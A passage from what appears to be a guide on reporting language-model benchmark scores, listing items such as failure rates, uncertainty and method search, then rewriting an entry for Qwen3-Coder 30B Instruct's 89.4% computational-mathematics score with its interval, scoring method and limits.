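6. **The failures.** Separate rates for truncated responses, refusals and unreadable answers.
7. **The uncertainty.** A standard error or interval, the number of runs, and a file with the result for each question.
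8. **The search.** How many methods and settings the evaluator tried for each model, and which questions guided the choice.
9. **A second method.** Its score, or a statement that nobody ran one.
10. **The comparisons.** A clear mark on every score in the table that came from a different method.

Raimondi and colleagues' table gives the overall score of Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct as 89.4, under the heading of normalized accuracy. Most of the details a reader needs are elsewhere in the paper. Brought together, with the interval and the limits added, the entry might read:

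> Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct ranked the correct answer first on 89.4% of 1,500 newly written, three-option questions in graduate-level computational mathematics (95% interval 87.8% to 91.0%, chance level 33.3%). We used likelihood scoring with no solved examples, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. The model wrote no reasoning or other text, so no responses were truncated or unreadable. We used the answers of eight models, including this one, to find questions that might be faulty, then corrected or removed those that were. This may slightly favor the eight over models tested later. We have no score for this model from a second method. The score shows that the model can usually tell a correct answer from two plausible wrong ones, but not that it can solve these problems without candidate answers. The closed models in this table wrote the number of an option instead,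 so their scores cannot be ranked against this one.
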